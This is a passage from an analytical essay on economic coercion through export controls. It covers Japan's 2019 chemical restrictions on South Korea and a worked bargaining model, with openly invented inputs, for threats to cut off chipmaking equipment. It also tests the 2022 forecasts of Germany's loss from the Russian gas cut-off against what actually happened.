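South Korea's government responded quickly, announcing in August 2019 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for domestic production of strategic goods, including the three chemicals. Korean companies and Japanese companies' plants in Korea increased production. Some of the hydrogen fluoride arriving from the United States may have been Japanese, since Japan's exports to the United States also rose. Shipping it that way would have preserved part of Korea's supply and part of Japan's sales.

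Makioka and Zhang found no average fall in Japanese production of chip-related goods, so the Japanese exporters' cost, C, seems to have been small overall. Other countries may have lost more. Korean imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 54.7 percent, and those from Germany fell by 72.6 percent. Makioka and Zhang suggest that fabs bought fewer machines because they expected to lack the chemicals to run them. This is plausible, but 2019 was a poor year for memory chips, and Korean companies had other reasons to cut investment.

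The controls did not produce a quick political concession. The Korean court ruling stood, and Seoul challenged Japan at the World Trade Organization. In March 2023, nearly four years later, a new South Korean government announced that a Korean foundation, rather than the Japanese companies, would compensate the victims. Japan lifted the chemical controls that month, and South Korea withdrew its complaint.

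Japan thus obtained much of what it had reportedly wanted, but the controls probably contributed little to this. South Korea had already found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, and its new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, wanted closer ties with Tokyo and Washington in response to North Korea's weapons programme.

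## A worked estimate and the assumptions that move it

The example below combines the parts of the estimate for a single threat. The inputs are invented, so the results show how the parts fit together, not what any government could obtain.

An imposer threatens to stop selling a kind of machine that it has no security reason to withhold. The target would lose 10 units a year, but only from one year after the cut-off, because its existing machines and stockpiles protect it at first. The losses end when it has its own replacement. Both sides discount future losses at 5 percent a year. If replacement takes T years, the target's total loss in today's value is:

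**L = (10/0.05) × (e^(−0.05) − e^(−0.05T))**

The imposer would lose 20 by carrying out the threat, so an equal split gives a concession of (L − 20)/2.

| Replacement takes | Target's loss | Concession if the imposer loses 20 in every case | Concession if the imposer's losses also end at replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 68.9 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 years | 34.5 | 7 | 12 |
| 3 years | 18.1 | none | 6 |

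If the fixed cost is 20 and replacement takes three years, a cut-off would hurt the imposer slightly more than the target, so the imposer gains nothing by threatening it.

In the last column, the imposer instead loses about 2.5 a year, which adds up to 20 over ten years. These losses stop once the target has its own machines, because the imposer would probably have lost those customers by then anyway. A yearly loss is more realistic for lost sales, while a fixed loss suits one-off damage such as a quarrel with an ally. With yearly losses, fast replacement weakens the threat but doesn't make it worthless.

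### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from the ten-year case with a fixed cost of 20, where the concession is 24. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Starting value | Worse for the imposer | Concession | Better for the imposer | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's yearly loss | 10 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 59 |
| Years until replacement | 10 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 38 |
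| Years before losses begin | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 29 |
| Imposer's cost | 20 | 40 | 14 | 10 | 29 |
| Chance that allies join | 100% | 50% | 11 | – | – |
| Net cost of retaliation | 0 | 40 | 4 | – | – |
| Target's belief in the threat | 100% | 50% | 12 | – | – |
| Imposer's share of the joint gains | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 3/4 | 47 |

*Without allies, the target loses only a fifth as much, as in the earlier example of insulator etching. The net cost of retaliation is what it costs the imposer minus what it costs the target.*

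The yearly loss matters most, and by more than the table suggests. Halving or doubling it covers a much narrower range than the earlier estimates of what a computing shortage would cost China, which differed by a factor of 37. If 10 is the geometric middle of a range that wide, the yearly loss could be between 1.6 and 61, and the concession between zero and about 200.

Replacement time also matters a lot, because forecasts for Chinese immersion scanners differ by up to ten years. The imposer's share of the gains, which is largely a guess, matters about as much. The delay before losses begin matters much less in this example. Allied support matters most when it is unlikely, because the imposer gains nothing from the threat if the chance that allies join is below about 11 percent.

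### Assumptions that interact

Halving either the yearly loss or the replacement time halves L and cuts the concession by 70 percent, to 7, because the imposer's cost magnifies any error in L. Halving both eliminates the concession, because the target would then lose only 17, less than the imposer would.

The delay before losses begin matters more when the target can replace the restricted tools sooner. An extra year of stockpiles removes 13 percent of the target's loss if replacement takes ten years, but 51 percent if it takes three. China therefore gains more from stockpiling tools it will soon be able to make than tools it can't make for a decade.

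Some assumptions also affect others. If allies refuse to join, the target has more reason to doubt that the imposer would accept the losses from a weaker ban. If ASML is right that controls speed up Chinese development, carrying out a threat shortens the replacement time.

Small errors in the same direction add up quickly. If the yearly loss, the replacement time, the chance of allied support and the target's belief in the threat are each a fifth lower than in the starting case, and the imposer's cost is a fifth higher, the concession falls from 24 to between 5 and 6.

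### Stating the result as a range

A single figure leaves out these differences. If replacement is equally likely to take three, five or ten years, and both sides know it, the average loss gives a concession of about 10, which matches none of the three cases. An imposer that relied on this figure would ask for less than half of what it could get in the ten-year case, and for something it could not get at all in the three-year case.

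A usable estimate specifies the imposer, the target, the demand and the date. The imposer and the target determine the costs and which machines are at stake. The date matters because the imposer would win 11 instead of 24 by making the same threat four years later, if the replacement date stayed the same.

The size of the demand matters because a government often has to accept or refuse it whole. Suppose meeting the demand would cost the target 20. The target does better by refusing if it can replace the machines in less than about 3.2 years. An equal split gives the imposer a concession that large only if replacement takes at least 8.6 years. For replacement times in between, a deal is possible, but the outcome depends on patience and skill, which the formula can't predict.

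An estimate with real inputs could take the same form. For example, the estimate might be that a Dutch threat in December 2026 to stop selling immersion scanners would probably win faster Chinese rare earth licences if China needed nine or more years to replace the scanners, and would fail if it needed three or fewer. Readers could then use replacement forecasts to judge whether the threat would work.

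### The German gas forecasts of 2022

Clayton and colleagues write that research on economic pressure still needs credible causal evidence on the effects of threats. Estimates of L can rarely be tested, because most cut-offs never happen. Germany's loss of Russian gas is an exception. Economists published forecasts of the damage months before Russia stopped the flow, so we can compare them with what happened.

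Germany was importing about 55 percent of its gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published on 7 March, analyzed what losing those imports would cost. It assumed that other suppliers would fill part of the gap, leaving Germany with 30 percent less gas. A revised version (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024) preserves the original results.

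Their most detailed model applied Baqaee and Farhi's production-network framework to 30 industries in 40 countries and simulated a loss below 0.3 percent of national spending. A shortcut based on the same theory used gas's share of national spending. If users can hardly replace gas, a shortage makes its price rise sharply, and that share rises steeply too. With an assumed rise in the share from 1.2 to 4.8 percent, the estimated loss was about 1 percent.

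As a more cautious check, they treated the economy as a single producer that combines gas with everything else. They set the elasticity of substitution at 0.1, below most published estimates, and got a loss of 2.2 percent of GDP. After adding a safety margin for effects the models left out, they forecast a loss of 0.5 to 3 percent.

The difference between a very low elasticity and zero turned out to matter most. Moll and Schularick, who had worked on the original forecast, reviewed the debate with Zachmann in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). They illustrate the difference with the single-producer model, in which a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 20 percent if the elasticity is zero, but by only 2.7 percent if it is 0.05. Gas is only about 1 percent of the economy's inputs, so even a little flexibility greatly reduces the loss.

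Tom Krebs of the University of Mannheim was the main critic. In *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (2022), he assumed that gas-intensive factories could hardly replace gas in the short run. In his main scenario, households and power stations saved what they could and industry had to give up 53 percent of its usual gas. The direct loss of production was 1.6 percent of GDP. He multiplied this by 2 to 5 to include losses at companies that depend on those factories, then added 2 to 4 percentage points for weaker spending.

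| Forecast | How easily could industry replace gas? | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues, many industries | Somewhat, partly by importing goods made with gas | under 0.3% to 1% |
| Bachmann and colleagues, single producer | Very little | 2.2% |
| Krebs, more gas from other countries | Hardly at all in gas-intensive factories | 3.2% to 7% |
| Krebs, main scenario | Hardly at all in gas-intensive factories | 5.2% to 12% |

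Germany's central bank forecast a loss of 5.1 percent. The highest figure, 12.7 percent, came from a study by the consultancy Prognos for a business association. The German trade union federation, which also had an interest in the result, paid for the first version of Krebs's study.

### What the cut-off actually cost

Russia sharply reduced its gas deliveries in June 2022 and stopped those through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of August. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used 20 percent less gas than in the same months of earlier years, and its industry used 26 percent less. If industry could not have replaced any of that gas, its output would have fallen by about 26 percent. Moll and colleagues show that output fell by nearly 20 percent in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest.

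The chemical company BASF shows how this was possible. In March its chief executive had asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" BASF's German plant could not easily make ammonia without gas, so the company then made much less there and imported it from its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper.

German GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, but as Krebs (2023) rightly argues in *The Energy Crisis in Germany*, that is the wrong comparison because forecasters had expected a much stronger recovery from the pandemic. Both sides therefore measure the loss against a spring 2022 forecast by German research institutes. Krebs puts the loss at 4.3 percent. Bachmann and colleagues put GDP 1.9 percent below the forecast over the year from July 2022, with the gap growing to 3 percent after one year.

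These results are closer than they look. Krebs's 4.3 percent appears to be the gap at the end of the first year, although one of his footnotes describes it as a sum of quarterly gaps. He also puts the total cost at €100 billion, or roughly 2.5 percent of a year's GDP. Averaged over a year, both estimates therefore fall within the original forecast of 0.5 to 3 percent. Krebs also starts measuring one quarter earlier, and Germany has revised its GDP figures several times.

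The gap includes the war's other effects on the German economy, such as making companies more uncertain, so gas alone may have cost less. But the spring forecast already allowed for some of the rise in energy prices, which makes the gap too small.

#### Which assumption held

The assumption of a low but positive elasticity held up well. Gas rose from about 1 to about 4 percent of national spending, as Bachmann and colleagues had assumed. If that share quadrupled while gas consumption fell by a fifth, the price must have risen about fivefold, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.14. This estimate is crude because the share was at 4 percent only at its peak, but it is much closer to 0.1 than to the values above 1 that economists use for long-run trade.

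The forecast of the total loss was partly lucky, because overestimating the shortage helped make up for effects the model left out. For the 20 percent shortage that actually occurred, the single-producer model with an elasticity of 0.1 gives a loss of only about 0.7 percent. The measured gap was larger, probably in part because high energy prices made people spend less on other things. Moll and colleagues call such effects the biggest omission from the original analysis. The economist James Hamilton, commenting on their paper, noted that all workers and machines stay in use in their simple model, which rules out a recession by assumption.

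Krebs argues that Germany avoided the worst case through government decisions and luck. His highest forecasts were for a severe gas shortage in industry, which never happened, so the outcome doesn't directly refute them. Moll and colleagues reply that mild weather in 2022 saved only 1.8 percent of normal gas use, while a drought and faults at French nuclear plants made things worse. They also calculate that if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April, German storage would still have been a quarter full at the end of winter. This assumes that consumption and imports from elsewhere would have stayed the same, but a sudden stop in April could have changed both.

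Moll and colleagues have the better case on substitution, but Krebs has a good point about what to count as a loss. German real wages fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest fall since records began in 1950. A government deciding whether to give in to a threat may care more about real wages than about GDP.

### How gas differs from chipmaking equipment

Norwegian gas heats a furnace as well as Russian gas does, so Germany could buy from other suppliers. Their extra deliveries covered about a third of its normal consumption, which kept the shortage to 20 percent. China, by contrast, could replace very few immersion scanners from abroad if the Netherlands stopped selling them.

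Flexibility helps much less when the shortage is nearly total. In the single-producer model with an elasticity of 0.05, a 20 percent cut in gas reduces output by 2.7 percent, but a 90 percent cut reduces it by 87 percent. Real economies can lose less if they have other ways to meet the same need. In 2007 Argentina cut its gas deliveries to Chile by more than 90 percent of the agreed volume, and Chile's central bank estimated the damage at only half a percentage point of GDP. Chile saved electricity and hurried to build terminals for importing liquefied gas. Multipatterning would not help Chinese fabs in the same way, because it takes up more scanner time.

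China's losses would also start later than Germany's, because factories burn gas as it arrives, while a scanner works for years. They would probably last longer too, because German companies changed fuels or suppliers within months, while China has spent more than two decades trying to build a competitive scanner.

Germany could also import ammonia and other products made with gas. China's equivalent would be to buy or rent advanced chips, but the United States restricts both. When the same group of allies controls the machines and the chips, it can block the kind of workaround that helped Germany most.

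Several economists who discussed the paper by Moll and colleagues doubted that its result would apply to other industries. Benjamin Harris asked why a shortage of chips during the pandemic had done more economic damage than the loss of Russian gas. Rebecca Freeman suggested that gas might have an unusually adaptable supply chain. Even so, carmakers found ways to use fewer chips. Ford shipped some cars without rear air-conditioning controls, and Peugeot went back to analogue speedometers.

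The German case is therefore a good reason to doubt claims that an input has no substitute, especially when they come from a company that wants to keep buying or selling it. It is a much weaker reason to expect that losing chipmaking equipment would cost China little.

The German gas case also shows that a threat can work because the target fears a much larger loss than it would actually suffer. In 2022 Jörg Kukies, a senior adviser to the German chancellor, said that the government would never be able to determine whether a cut-off would cost 2 percent or 10 percent of GDP. Germany kept buying Russian gas, and Moll and colleagues write that fear of retaliation was partly why many observers thought it was soft on other sanctions and on support for Ukraine. Russia's bargaining power depended on the loss that German ministers feared. Once Russia had stopped the gas and Germany had got through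 the winter, Russia had little left to threaten it with.
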